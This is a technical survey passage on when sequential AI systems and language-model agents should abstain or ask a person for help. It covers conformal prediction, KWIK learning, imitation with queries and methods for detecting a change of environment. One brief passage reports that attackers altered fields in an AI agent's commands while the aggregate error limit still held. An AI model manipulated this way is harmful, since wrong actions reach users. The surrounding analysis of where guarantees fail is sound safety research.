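Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Skip*, applied confidence bounds to a group of language-model agents that work on a problem in turn. Two agents propose solutions, a third checks them and a fourth writes a summary. A controller decides whether to skip the check or the summary, and it abstains by running the step as usual. A threshold for skipping is acceptable if no skip lowered the score on any past case, the upper bound on such losses is at most 15%, and the average score doesn't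 fall. The controller uses the acceptable threshold that saves the most computation.

With no losses in 150 past coding cases, the paper's Wilson formula gave an upper bound of 0.5% on the loss rate at 80% confidence. This is too optimistic, because a true rate of 0.5% would still give a 47% chance of seeing no losses in 150 cases. The exact bound, at which that chance falls to 20%, is about 1.1%. The Wilson formula is an approximation that works poorly when no losses have been observed.

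Each bound is meant to hold for one threshold chosen in advance, but the controller compares many to find the best and may pick one that looked safe by luck. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't account for this search. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method does, by dividing the allowed chance of a misleading result among the thresholds it tries.

Two proposals can also share a mistake that past cases don't reveal. On one set of 100 coding problems, always skipping the check lowered the share of correct programs from 63% to 61%, because on two problems both proposed programs had the same bug. The controller avoided this by skipping the check only if both programs passed the available tests. Otherwise it ran the check and then decided whether to skip the summary, so it could abstain from skipping one step and still skip a later one.

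### Conformal prediction and the robot that asks

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from the ranks of past scores, so the scores themselves need not be calibrated. To keep the error rate within ε:

1. Collect N past cases in which the right action is known.
2. For each case, record the confidence that the software gave to the right action.
3. Sort these N values from lowest to highest and set the threshold at number (N + 1)ε, rounded down.
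4. In a new case, keep every action whose confidence is at or above the threshold. Act if exactly one remains, and otherwise abstain.

With 99 cases and ε = 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest value. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it falls below the threshold and the right action is removed is at most 10%. The software can act wrongly only if that happens, so the joint probability of acting and being wrong is also at most 10%.

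The best-known use of this method for abstention in a chain is KnowNo. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for robots that follow instructions in everyday language. If a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, it should ask which. A language model lists four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here" and gives each option a probability. If more than one option is above the threshold, the robot asks a person to choose.

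For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on whole sequences. For each past sequence, they recorded the lowest confidence the model gave to the right action at any step, and set the threshold from these values. If the lowest value in a new sequence is above the threshold, the right action remains available at every step. The robot can therefore apply the same threshold at each step without knowing what comes later, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

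Setting one threshold for the whole chain also takes less data than guaranteeing each step separately. For a 1% error budget, the company would need at least 99 complete refunds. If it split that budget evenly across twenty steps, allowing 0.05% for each, and calibrated them separately, it would need at least 1,999 cases for every step.

In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's partly unknown preferences. The target was success in 75% of trials.

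| Method | Task success | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Keep the likeliest options until their probabilities reach a set total | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never ask | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came close to its target, but it needed help in nearly every trial. When the confidence score is poor, the guarantee still holds, but KnowNo asks more questions. In a different task with an 85% target, KnowNo was run with GPT-3.5, an older model that was biased towards certain answer letters. It still met the target for choosing the right plan, but it asked for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% when run with a version of PaLM 2.

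### What breaks the guarantee

The basic conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new cases, so an unlucky calibration set can give a threshold that is too low. Ren and colleagues allowed for this by using 400 calibration cases and aiming above the target. Being 99% sure of 85% success with that many cases requires aiming for about 89%.

The guarantee is also an average over cases, so a system can meet it while failing on every case of one kind. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found this in a test where attackers tried to change particular fields in an AI agent's commands. With a 10% limit on errors over all fields, the overall error rate was 2.9%, but every attacked field was wrong. Calibrating each kind of field separately reduced the error rate on those fields to zero. The refund company should likewise set a separate limit for payments.

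The system's own actions can also break the guarantee by changing the contexts it encounters. KnowNo's simplest version avoids this because each calibration sequence follows the right actions, so the robot encounters the same kinds of contexts as in calibration until its first mistake. This requires people to always answer the robot correctly and each step to have only one right action. For example, if clerks may either request a photograph or accept the customer's word, software that requests photographs more often than the clerks did will process different files from those in calibration.

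Calibrating on complete runs of the system itself avoids part of this problem. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves a guarantee that requires only that past and future runs be interchangeable as wholes, so each action can depend on everything that happened earlier in its run.

But changing the threshold changes the runs. Cases recorded at a 95% threshold may not show what would happen at 99%, because the software would have abstained more often and a clerk might have taken a case in another direction. Xu and colleagues similarly prove that records of complete runs can't show what would have happened if a step had been skipped, so they ran each problem again with one step removed. The refund company could rerun cases at different thresholds in a test copy of its system, then check the chosen threshold on new runs.

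### Checking again as evidence arrives

Evidence that a case is going wrong may build up over several steps, so it may help for the software to reassess the whole case after each step. But repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly stops 5% of good cases, twenty independent checks would stop 64% of them.

One solution is to divide the error budget among the checks. Chen and colleagues did this in a version of ProbeID that checks the replies after 8 test inputs, then 16, and so on up to 512. It rejected the detectable impostors after an average of 12.5 inputs, while a version with a fixed number of inputs needed 64 to stop accepting them.

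Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use a test that stays valid however often the system checks. After each step, another model scores the agent's progress. The test compares how likely the scores so far would be in a run that fails and in one that succeeds:

$$M_t=\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}$$

In a run that will succeed, M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with £1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the money reaching £20 is at most 5%, no matter how long the game lasts. So a system that stops a run when M reaches 1/α will stop at most a fraction α of the runs that would have succeeded.

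A stopped run that would have succeeded is a false abstention, so this guarantee limits the less dangerous error. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead. The refund software would then pay only once the evidence for success over failure reached 1/α. If 10% of refunds would go wrong and α is 5%, the software would wrongly pay at most 5% of those, or 0.5% of all refunds.

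Ville's inequality requires the exact ratio, but the designer has to estimate it from past runs. E-valuator corrects for errors in the estimate by finding the highest value of M in each successful past run and setting the threshold from those maxima, much as KnowNo uses the lowest confidence in each sequence. It needs at least 59 successful runs to give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

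The table shows results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a deliberately loose limit of 40% on false alarms.

| Stopping rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score with a threshold set from past runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

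Calibrating the raw score did not reliably keep false alarms within the limit either. Calibration doesn't determine what share of successful runs will fall below a given score at some point.

### When to quit

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of Chow's rule at every token of a language model's answer. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns a fixed reward r between them. A small network uses the model's internal state to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. The model stops as soon as the estimate falls below r. With the costs of £100 and £1 used earlier, r would be 0.99.

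They compared this with methods that decide at a fixed point, either before the answer starts or after a set number of tokens. On competition maths problems, Phi-3 got 16% right without abstaining. When it abstained on 90% of problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best fixed-point method. For Qwen2.5, which got 43% right without abstaining, the figures were 91% and 75%. Even 91% is far too low for a long chain, and reaching it meant answering only 10% of the problems.

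The rule can stop too early because its estimate of the value of continuing ignores the option to abstain later. Suppose r is 0.9 and the chance of success is now 60%, but the next few steps will reveal whether it is 99.9% or 20%, with about equal probability. Abstaining now earns 0.9. Continuing, then abstaining only if the chance turns out to be 20%, earns about 0.95 on average. Davidov and colleagues call this the option value of waiting, and they prove that their rule beats a later fixed check if runs with a low chance of success cannot recover before that check.

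Waiting does little harm with a maths answer because nobody acts on the unfinished text. At the refund desk, the software can wait while it reads the file, but it should decide whether to hand over the case before it pays. The fixed reward is another limitation, since the value of handing over a case may change as the case proceeds. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting the reward vary with the state of the answer.

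### How much a few abstentions can achieve

Huang, Hou and Tan (2026) show in *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* that a small allowance for abstention can sharply reduce errors. In best-arm identification, a learner tries several options, gets a noisy result each time and then names the option with the best average. A company might choose between couriers this way. The learner makes T trials in total and may answer "inconclusive" in a share α of such problems.

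Without abstention, the average error rate over many problems falls no faster than 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many trials. With any fixed allowance α, it falls exponentially. For a large T and a small α, the error rate is roughly

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha^2T}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

where κ measures how common near-ties between the best two options are. Most errors come from near-ties, so the learner can remove nearly all of them by abstaining when the leading options are too close to separate.

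Suppose a learner compares two options whose true averages vary from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 1, and each trial has noise of the same size. After 5,000 trials of each option, the learner abstains on the problems where the two options' results are closest.

| Share of problems left inconclusive | Share with a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45% |
| 1% | 0.12% |
| 2% | 0.017% |
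| 3% | 0.0014% |

The exponential improvement holds on average over problems of varying difficulty. For a single problem with a fixed gap between the options, the error rate already falls exponentially without abstention, and Huang and colleagues prove that abstaining adds a smaller improvement.

The refund software would gain as much only if its errors were also concentrated in cases it could identify as close. An imitator that has misread a date may rate its next action as certain, so a small allowance for doubtful cases would not catch the mistake. Errors in near-ties also do little harm in Huang and colleagues' problem, because the second-best courier is almost as good as the best, whereas an error in a close refund decision can send £500 to the wrong person.

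## Learners with guarantees about when to stop or ask

A threshold set from past cases is reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones, and the refund software's own actions can change the cases it receives. Several methods from learning theory let a learner answer "I don't know" and limit both its errors and its abstentions even when the inputs change. They depend on other assumptions instead, mostly about which rules the expert might be following.

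### Knowing what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a strict standard called KWIK. The learner starts with a set of possible rules that includes the true one. At each step, it gets an input and either predicts the output or says "I don't know." If it says "I don't know," it then observes the output. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε. The chance of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of abstentions in a run must stay within a fixed limit.

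This standard suits chains of decisions because δ limits the error rate over the whole chain, so there is no need to divide an error budget among the steps. The guarantee must also hold for any sequence of inputs, including inputs caused by the learner's own actions.

The simplest KWIK learner is an exact-match table, like the one in Ought's plan, that abstains once for each new input. A learner with a finite list of rules can abstain less often. It keeps every rule that fits the observations so far, predicts when all of them agree, and abstains when they don't. After each abstention, the learner sees the answer, which rules out at least one rule, so a learner with N rules abstains at most N − 1 times.

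Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where a fight breaks out if one patron, the instigator, is present without another, the peacemaker. With four patrons, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, there are twelve possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Suppose Ben is the instigator and Dan the peacemaker.

| Who is in the bar | Pairs predicting a fight | Pairs predicting no fight | Learner's answer | Result | Pairs left |
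|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben | 4 | 8 | I don't know | Fight | 4 |
| Ann | 2 | 2 | I don't know | No fight | 2 |
| Ann, Cara | 0 | 2 | No fight | No fight | 2 |
| Ben, Cara | 1 | 1 | I don't know | Fight | 1 |

The learner has abstained three times out of a maximum of eleven, and will never need to abstain again. On the third night, it could answer without having identified the peacemaker. With 20 patrons, this method needs at most 379 abstentions, while keeping a table of every possible group could require over a million.

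Forbidding mistakes can force a learner to abstain far more often. Suppose a refund is valid only if certain of n yes-or-no conditions all hold, and the learner doesn't know which ones. A learner that is allowed mistakes can guess "not valid" whenever it is unsure, and it will make at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times, which is about a million for 40 conditions.

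Inconsistent experts also make the learner abstain more often. If clerks approve a certain kind of claim with some fixed probability, a KWIK learner has to abstain until it has seen enough decisions to estimate that probability. Li and colleagues' bound is ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that the estimate is within one percentage point (ε = 0.01), the bound is about 18,400 observations for a single kind of claim.

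*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies how much less a learner needs to abstain if it may make a few mistakes. Suppose there are a million possible rules and each input has two possible answers. The learner abstains whenever at least 1,000 of the remaining rules disagree with the majority. This can happen at most 1,000 times, because each abstention removes at least 1,000 rules. Otherwise the learner follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules remain, and the learner can switch to the strict method of abstaining whenever any of them disagree. Allowing one mistake therefore reduces the maximum number of abstentions from 999,999 to about 2,000.

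*Reliable prediction*, an essay on predicting people's answers, discusses KWIK as a way to predict only where the predictions are reliable. It also considers active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions, but warns that these can be "weird" and uninformative. A KWIK learner asks only about inputs it encounters.

### Acting only where the plausible models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for experts who sometimes act at random and for environments that never restart. A crashed simulator can begin again, but a company cannot restart its relationship with a customer. The imitator begins with a list of models of the expert, finite or countably infinite, and gives each a starting weight. At each step, it does the following:

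1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the expert chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives to that action.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With the probability left over, it asks the expert to choose.

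Suppose two models remain. One gives a 70% probability that a clerk would pay this refund and a 30% probability that the clerk would refuse it, while the other gives 50% to each. The imitator pays with probability 50%, refuses with probability 30% and asks with probability 20%. If both models gave 60% and 40%, it would never ask. A confidence threshold would trigger abstention in that case, but the imitator already has the probabilities of the clerks' choices and only has to reproduce them.

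The safety guarantee comes from using the lowest probability. As long as the true model of the expert is among those kept, the imitator's own probability of choosing an action never exceeds the expert's. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the expert's answer adds θ times the expert's probability for that action, so the total at each step is at most 1 + θ times the expert's probability. If θ never exceeds 10% in a twenty-step refund, an event that clerks would cause once in 10,000 refunds will occur at most 1.1^20, or about 6.7, times in 10,000.

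Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among those kept for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is 1% and α is 0.01%, that probability is at least 99%. Their limit on questions is

$$E\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right]\le s,\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The imitator may go on asking forever, but ever more rarely. It follows that the expected number of questions in t steps is at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3).

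The other main theorem concerns an event that has probability p over t steps when the expert always acts. With the imitator in charge, the probability that this event occurs while the true model stays among those kept is at most

$$\frac{t^2s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2s}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

This bound tends to zero as p does, but extremely slowly, because p appears only inside logarithms. With two actions, twenty steps and the values of w and α above, the bound drops below 100% only if p has more than half a million zeros after the decimal point. The theorem shows that some protection exists in general, but the bound is too loose to use in planning a refund desk.

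The imitator did far better in a simulation than these bounds suggest. It took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, who would each quit if they noticed that the recommendations no longer matched their taste. In twenty runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 questions per run on average, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three steps in eight, so it asked at about 4% of the steps where it had a decision to make. If all of the roughly half a million possible models of the agent started with equal weight, the bound would not limit the number of questions until about 2 × 10^50 steps had passed.

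The simulated agent was one of the models on the list, as the theorems require. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is often unrealistic, since a computer model of a person will never be exact. The designer also has to set α well below w without knowing w. The bounds on unlikely events also require that customers and the expert react to an action the same way regardless of who chose it.

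### Stopping when the environment has changed

The next method deals with a known change of environment. Suppose the refund company buys a competitor. The company has full records from its own desk, but the competitor's system saved only what each file looked like at every step, not what the clerks did. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example from driving, where a developer has complete data from its own cars but only dashcam footage from a new city, which doesn't show how the drivers steered.

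Their method, SeqRejectron, produces a policy and a rule for when to stop. It has two goals:

- **Completeness:** in the training environment, the probability that the policy stops before the end of a chain is at most ε.
- **Soundness:** in the new environment, the policy's expected cost before it stops exceeds the expert's cost under the same stopping rule by at most ε. This difference is the stopped regret.

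A policy that always stops at once is sound but useless, and one that never stops is complete but may be dangerous.

SeqRejectron extends Rejectron, a method for single decisions that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020. Rejectron picks a rule that fits the labelled examples from the old source. It then looks for other rules that fit those examples about as well but disagree with the first on the unlabelled new ones, and it abstains where they disagree.

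The obvious extension is to run Rejectron separately at each of the H steps. If each step has an error rate of γ, the error rate for the whole chain can reach Hγ, and an error can cost up to C, the largest possible cost of a chain. Keeping the regret below ε therefore requires a γ of about ε/(HC). The data required grows as 1/γ², so it grows as H². A twenty-step refund would need about 400 times as many records as a single decision, and a hundred-step chain would need about 10,000 times as many.

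SeqRejectron avoids this by judging whole chains. In its basic form, every policy always takes the same action in the same state:

1. It keeps all the candidate policies that match every recorded action, and picks any one of them as the base policy.
2. It uses the unlabelled cases from the new environment to choose a small set of validators from the other candidates it kept.
3. In use, it follows the base policy as long as every validator would take the same action. It stops before the first step at which any validator disagrees.

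If the expert's policy were one of the validators, the software would always stop before it first departed from the expert's policy. The company doesn't know which candidate is the expert's, and using all of them as validators could make the software stop far too often. Goel and colleagues prove that a small set of validators is enough.

The proof starts with a simpler problem, in which an opponent draws one candidate policy at random from some distribution and the learner draws K validators from the same distribution. In any recorded case, each of these K + 1 policies first disagrees with the base policy at some step. The validators fail only if the opponent's policy disagrees strictly before all of them. The K + 1 draws are exchangeable, so each policy is equally likely to disagree first, and the chance that the opponent's is strictly first is at most 1/(K + 1), or 5% with 19 validators.

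The learner doesn't know the opponent's distribution, but the problem can be treated as a game in which the learner has a good reply to every distribution the opponent might choose. The minimax theorem then gives the learner a single random way of choosing validators that works equally well against every candidate, including the unknown expert. The result doesn't depend on how many steps a case has, because each case contributes only one number, the step of the first disagreement.

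The full method draws several validator sets and combines them, in case one draw is unlucky. Let m be the number of labelled cases from the old environment, n the number of unlabelled cases from the new one, and η the tolerance for validators that react too late. If |Π| is the number of candidate policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{stopping rate}\le\frac{2Z}{m},\qquad \text{regret}\le C\left(\eta+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}}+\frac{3Z}{n}\right)$$

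$$Z=\left(\lceil\log_2(5/\delta)\rceil\,\lceil 2/\eta\rceil+1\right)\log|\Pi|+\log(5/\delta)$$

These formulas leave out a small term for approximate computation. With 1,000 candidate policies, δ = 5% and η = 10%, SeqRejectron uses up to 140 validators. Given 200,000 cases from each environment, it stops in at most 1% of chains at the old desk, and its regret at the new desk is at most about 15% of the largest possible cost. When the environment stayed the same, Foster and colleagues' argument limited departures from the clerks' actions to 0.5% of refunds with 2,000 records. Protection against an arbitrary change requires much more data and gives a weaker limit.

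The guarantee also doesn't cover how often the software will stop at the new desk. If the competitor's files look nothing like the company's own, the software may stop at the first step every time. Goel and colleagues can put a limit on how often this happens only when the change between the environments is itself limited.

### Random experts and handovers

When the expert sometimes acts at random, SeqRejectron adds up the differences between two plausible policies over the chain and stops when the total passes a threshold. Stopping at the first difference would be too strict, because the policies may differ slightly at every step. The difference at each step is the squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ√(p_a q_a), where p_a and q_a are the two policies' probabilities for action a. If one policy pays with probability 60% and the other with probability 50%, the distance is 0.005 at one step and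 adds up to 0.5 over 100 such steps.

This version can need far more data. The fastest-growing term in the bound on labelled cases grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε multiplies that term by 32. Goel and colleagues prove that growth of 1/ε³ is unavoidable, but nobody knows whether the gap can be closed.

Stopped regret ignores everything after the stop, so the software could offer a customer a refund that the rules forbid, then stop and leave a clerk to deal with it. Goel and colleagues also define a switched regret, which compares the total loss over a chain that the expert takes over with the loss if the expert had acted throughout. They prove limits on this too, so the software usually can't leave the expert in a hopeless position, which is a guarantee that a company needs if it hands cases to clerks.

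SeqRejectron can also work if no candidate matches the expert exactly. If the best candidate departs from the expert in a fraction Δ of chains, the stopping rate and the relative regret include a term that grows as √Δ. When Δ is 1%, that term is about 10%, ignoring constant factors. The result also holds when the two environments have different experts, as at two companies with separate staff, provided that some candidate closely matches both experts.

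Goel and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated lunar lander that learned in calm conditions and then faced wind and a stronger initial push. With a suitable threshold, the lander rarely handed over control in calm conditions but often did so in the wind, and it performed better with handovers than the same policy did without them. Each of the 20 trials used 30 labelled and 30 unlabelled landings. The experiment used only three validators and chose them with a shortcut instead of the game in the proof, so it supports the general idea more than the exact algorithm.

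No efficient algorithm has yet been proven to work for experts who act at random. The method also treats the change as completely unknown, although a company often knows something about it, such as a new return window. Goel and colleagues suggest using such knowledge to make the stopping rule more precise.

### Asking before an irreparable mistake

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, deal with mistakes that nothing can repair. At each step, the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μ_t be the probability that step t causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product

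$$\mu_1\mu_2\cdots\mu_T$$

and the regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The learner never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

The usual goal in learning theory is for the average regret per step to approach zero, which is too weak when one mistake can be catastrophic. If each of T steps has a 1/T chance of catastrophe, the average regret becomes tiny as T grows, but the chance of at least one catastrophe stays at about 63%. Plaut and colleagues instead require both the total regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question to approach zero.

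To know when to ask, the learner has to use what it learned in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of safety by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, which reveals nothing about the other sections. With L = 1, the wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section, where it causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 20,000. Over a million steps, a learner that asks about only 1,000 sections has to guess in the other 9,000. It will guess wrong about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 80,000, even though the mentor is always safe. Plaut and colleagues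 prove that any learner has a worst case like this if the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a simple enough set. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the set contains every combination of yes-or-no answers. For example, rules of the form "accept returns up to some number of days" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule accepts a later return while refusing an earlier one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. For inputs in the worst possible order, Plaut and colleagues require a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite.

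The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and updates the weights by querying the mentor at random steps. It also queries the mentor whenever the mentor has not chosen the proposed action in any sufficiently similar situation. The weights limit how often the learner departs from the mentor, and the similarity rule limits the harm of each departure.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version. Suppose one number describes each situation and the learner takes a million steps. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the learner departs from the mentor about 32 times, and each departure adds at most 0.001L to the risk. The total added risk is about 0.03L, and the learner asks at about 3% of steps.

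These figures get much worse when a situation has more features. With n features, the share of steps on which the learner asks a question shrinks only as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Over a million steps, that share is about 18% for three features and 53% for ten. A refund file has far more than ten features, unless someone finds a very compact way to describe it.

The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee from safety to reward. A learner facing two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, can't tell which to choose without help. With a mentor, the learner's average reward per step can approach the mentor's even if nothing ever resets. This is because the safety guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the similarity assumption. The learner's chance of ending up in any given group of situations must therefore be close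 to the mentor's, so it is unlikely to drift into situations the mentor would rarely be in. The reward regret is at most T + 1 times the limit on the total added risk of catastrophe, which is small enough that the average regret per step approaches zero.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem. They suggest that starting the learner with a set of past cases, instead of no knowledge, could reduce the number of questions it asks.

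### When someone inserts difficult cases

Suppose a fraud ring hides specially designed claims among ordinary refund claims. The software that reviews them should rarely ask a clerk about ordinary claims, but it should not be penalized heavily for asking about the ring's claims. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a model of this problem. Ordinary inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, and an adversary may insert any number of others. The learner never finds out which are which. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary. The same rule determines the right answer for all inputs, including inserted ones.

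If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can do very well. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give it a score for how much remains uncertain about the rule. For each input, the learner works out what the score would be after a "yes" and after a "no". If both would leave more than three quarters of the current score, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave the higher score, so a mistake removes at least a quarter of the uncertainty. The score starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, where d is the VC dimension and β is a number the designer chooses, and it never falls below 1. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

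$$\frac{d\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}$$

and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most 2T/β. With β equal to T, d = 10 and a million inputs, this means at most 480 mistakes and an average of no more than two needless abstentions.

Without that knowledge, the results are much worse. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives the first method that works for every set of rules with a finite VC dimension. Its mistakes and needless abstentions both grow roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues improved this to √(dT) for the two combined, which is about 3,200 for T = 1,000,000 inputs and d = 10, ignoring constants. The designer can also choose any α with 0 ≤ α < 1 and get about T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) needless abstentions. In this example, cutting the mistakes to about 32 would raise the needless abstentions to about 316,000.

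No learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The proof uses a sequence of similar-looking blocks, one of which is chosen at random to be the ordinary block. Every block contains inputs on which any guess may be wrong. A learner that guesses on these inputs makes mistakes in all the blocks. If it abstains instead, a fixed share of its abstentions falls in the ordinary block, because it can't tell which block that is.

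These limits apply to an adversary who prepares all the inserted inputs in advance. A real fraud ring would watch which claims succeed and adapt. Blanchard and colleagues nearly match this trade-off against adaptive adversaries for some structured sets of rules, such as those that compare a weighted sum of features with a cutoff. Yu and Blanchard left open whether a similar result is possible for every set of rules with a finite VC dimension.

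Their learners can also work when an abstention never reveals the right answer. This matters if the company sends doubtful claims to another department that doesn't report its decisions.

### What a company would have to know

All these methods replace trust in a confidence score with some knowledge about the expert or the environment.

| Method | What the designer needs | What happens after an abstention |
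|---|---|---|
| KWIK with a list of rules | A finite list that includes the true rule, and consistent answers | The learner sees the right answer and continues |
| Cohen and colleagues | A weighted list of models that includes the expert, and a rough idea of the true model's weight | The expert acts and the imitator learns from it |
| Goel and colleagues | A set of candidate policies, labelled cases from the old environment and unlabelled ones from the new | The software stops, and the expert may finish the chain |
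| Plaut and colleagues | A simple set of policies that includes the mentor's, and an accurate measure of similarity | The mentor shows the right action and the learner continues |
| Blanchard and colleagues | A set of rules with finite VC dimension that includes the true one, and correct labels | The learner may or may not see the right answer |

KWIK's assumptions are realistic for small, exact tasks, such as Ought's lambda-calculus evaluator, where the same context always requires the same action. Some steps at the refund desk are similar. If the return window is either 14 or 30 days for all orders, one question about a twenty-day-old purchase is enough to learn which. The rules for judging a customer's complaint are much harder to list.

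Blanchard and colleagues give the example of speculative execution, in which a processor guesses the result of a condition and starts work before evaluating it. The processor always learns the true result soon afterwards, and a wrong guess only wastes some work. A self-driving car with a backup driver resembles the settings of Goel and colleagues and of Plaut and colleagues, because an expert is present and can take over. But the driver has to react in time, and the car has to recognise an unfamiliar road.

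For software built on a language model, a designer could approximate Cohen and colleagues' imitator with an ensemble that takes each action with the lowest probability any of its models gives. The guarantee would no longer apply, because none of the models would match the clerks exactly. The company could still measure how often the software asks and how often it acts wrongly, but it would again have to rely on test cases.

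## What happens at a step where the system abstains

Abstaining reduces errors only if the fallback makes fewer mistakes than the software would have made on the same steps. In the earlier example of 1,000 refund steps, the software made 20 mistakes on the steps it kept and handed 200 steps to clerks. It would have been wrong on 80 of those 200, so abstaining helps only if the clerks' error rate is below 40%. If the clerks are wrong on 5% of them, they add 10 mistakes. Counting these raises the error rate across all steps from 2% to 3%, and the chance of at least one mistake in a twenty-step refund from 33% to 46%.

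A clerk's usual error rate may also be too optimistic here, because the software keeps the easy steps and passes on the hard ones.

### Asking a person

In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) taught a learner to drive a simulated car on a highway by letting it ask a teacher for help. The learner asks in unfamiliar situations, where the nearest recorded example is unusually far away, and in ambiguous ones, where its confidence in the best action is below a threshold. It needs both tests because a model can be very confident in a region where it has no examples. After asking, the learner waits and keeps observing its surroundings. If the situation changes and the learner becomes confident again, it carries on without an answer.

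The teacher can also correct a mistake after the car has made it. Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of deciding when the teacher should give a demonstration.

| When the teacher demonstrates | Demonstrations needed | Time in contact with other cars after training |
|---|---|---|
| When she thinks it would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| When the car asks, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| When the car asks, with several adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
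| Only to correct mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| When the car asks, and to correct mistakes | 703 | 0% |

The car chose well when to ask for a demonstration, since it needed far fewer than the teacher thought it did. It stopped asking once it was confident everywhere, but it still sometimes merged too close to another car. It was confident when it made these mistakes, so asking couldn't remove them, but corrections did.

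Corrections alone needed fewer demonstrations than the combined method, but the car had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188. The teacher also had to watch constantly, with the simulation slowed to less than half its normal speed. She was one of the paper's two authors, so other teachers might get different results.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) leaves the decision to intervene to a person, who watches the car, takes over when she thinks it is in danger, and keeps control until she hands it back. The car learns from what she does while she is in control. DAgger, by contrast, can switch control between the person and the car at every step, which feels to a driver like a delay in the steering and can make her overcorrect.

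Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. After training with behaviour cloning, the car left the road six times and had one collision. With DAgger, it left the road once and had one collision, and with HG-DAgger, it did neither. The test was short, so they treat the result only as a sign that the method deserves more testing.

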